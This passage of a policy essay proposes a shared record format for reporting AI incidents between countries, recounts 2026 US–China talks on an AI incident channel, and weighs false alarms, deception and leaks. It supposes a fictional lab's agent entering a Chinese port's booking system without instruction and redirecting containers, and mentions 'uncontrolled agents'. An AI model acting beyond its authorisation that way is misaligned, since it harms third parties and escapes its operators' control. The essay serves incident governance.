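A lab can't fill in 29 fields during the first hour of an incident. The table gives a suggested shorter record that partner countries could share, and an even shorter alert for a rival country.

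| Field | Record for partners | Alert to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Agency, case number and a contact who answers at night | The same |
| Timing | When the event began, when the operator noticed and when it stopped | When it began and whether it is still going on |
| Event | One or two sentences on what the system did | One sentence |
| Intention | Attack, misuse or uninstructed action, and how sure the sender is | Whether the sender's government or the operator intended it, and how sure the sender is |
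| Harm | Known harm and what could still happen | Only harm that may reach the recipient |
| Systems affected | Countries and types of system | Systems in the recipient's country |
| Technical traces | Network addresses and file fingerprints | Only those the recipient needs to find or block the activity |
| Model | Name and version | Nothing, unless people in the recipient's country use the model |
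| Handling | Who may see the record and when the next update is due | The same |

The record states the facts of an incident, and each country applies its own legal label. If a German official reads that an agent entered a port's booking system without instruction and delayed two ships, they can decide whether that counts as a serious incident in the EU. A record that said only "control incident" would be much less useful to a country that doesn't have the term.

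### The US proposal to China

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The first Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to *Bessent*, an Associated Press story (Sedensky, 2026). The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out was probably wise, because a dispute over chips could have delayed the proposal for years.

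China accepted the idea within a week. After President Xi's state visit, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government called it AI in its own statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

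Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. A week after the agreement, Axios reported that Bessent still "plans to propose" a notification process. The interview may have predated the article, or the two governments may have agreed to have a channel but not how to use it. Bessent told Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled agents, and criminals or other groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks.

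On 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan. By then, according to EconoTimes, the plan was for either government to quickly alert the other to a serious incident "involving its models". This wording could leave some incidents unreported. If a gang in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack American hospitals, China might not know, and the United States might not consider it an incident involving its own models.

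The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. President Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but the Reuters story reporting this, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention the incident channel. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions that week, so the two governments are evidently willing to talk about safety while they compete. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

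### What a rival could usefully be told

Suppose an agent from Larkfield AI, the fictional American lab, gets into the booking system of a Chinese port and starts redirecting containers. The port's security staff see commands coming from American addresses. If relations are tense, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the US military is testing a way to disrupt their supplies.

A short message could make a dangerous response less likely. The US government would tell China that an incident is under way, that nobody intended it, and that the port and two others using the same software may be affected. It would also share the network addresses and when Larkfield expects to cut the agent off. China doesn't need to know how Larkfield trained the model or which safeguards failed.

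The US government can send this message only if Larkfield has noticed the problem and reported it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been no use during that time. International warnings therefore depend on domestic reporting, and the White House's reporting process for labs is still unfinished.

The country receiving a warning call also has to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking. Regular test messages and alerts about small incidents would help officials learn who is on the other end and what a normal message looks like.

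### False alarms, deception and leaks

The first alert about an incident is often wrong, and acting on a false alert can be expensive. In an invented example, closing a port for a day costs $5 million and a real rogue agent would do $40 million of damage. Closing the port in response to an alert then makes sense only if more than one alert in eight is real. But if searching the port's logs for a network address costs $5,000 and would let staff stop a real agent in time, the search is worth doing even if only one alert in a thousand is real. Alerts should therefore help the recipient take an inexpensive first step and include the sender's level of confidence. Both governments would also need to treat corrections as normal.

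Deception is harder to deal with. A government that had deliberately attacked the port could claim that a rogue agent did it. The agent's instructions and logs would show whether the attack was deliberate, but the sender holds them and is unlikely to hand them over. If the traffic stops at the promised time, that shows only that the sender can stop the agent, which a deliberate attacker could also do.

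Some information is more convincing than an apology, though. If the United States tells China about a backdoor into the port's system that Chinese staff hadn't found, it gives up access that an attacker would want to keep. This isn't proof of good faith, because an attacker could reveal one backdoor and keep another. A sender could also invent an incident to get its rival to shut down a healthy system, which is another reason to begin with log searches.

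Governments can also deceive each other by saying nothing. The Soviet Union didn't publicly acknowledge the 1986 Chernobyl disaster until two days after the explosion, when radiation had already set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Later that year, countries agreed on a convention that requires prompt notification of nuclear accidents likely to affect other states. Foreign instruments can detect a large release of radiation and help trace it, so a government that hides one will probably be caught. An AI agent working through hijacked computers may never be traced to the country it came from, which makes a similar agreement on AI incidents much harder to check.

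Leaks would do the most damage if alerts listed vulnerable systems. An alert that named American ports with the same software flaw would give Chinese intelligence targets, which is why the shorter version in the table covers only systems in the recipient's country. Even this version can help an attacker if the same software runs elsewhere, so the sender should warn its own operators and its allies first, provided this takes minutes, not days.

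Labs may also report less to their own government if they think a candid account could reach the Chinese government. The US government could reduce that fear by publishing a list of the report fields it may share abroad and withholding the rest of each report from other countries.
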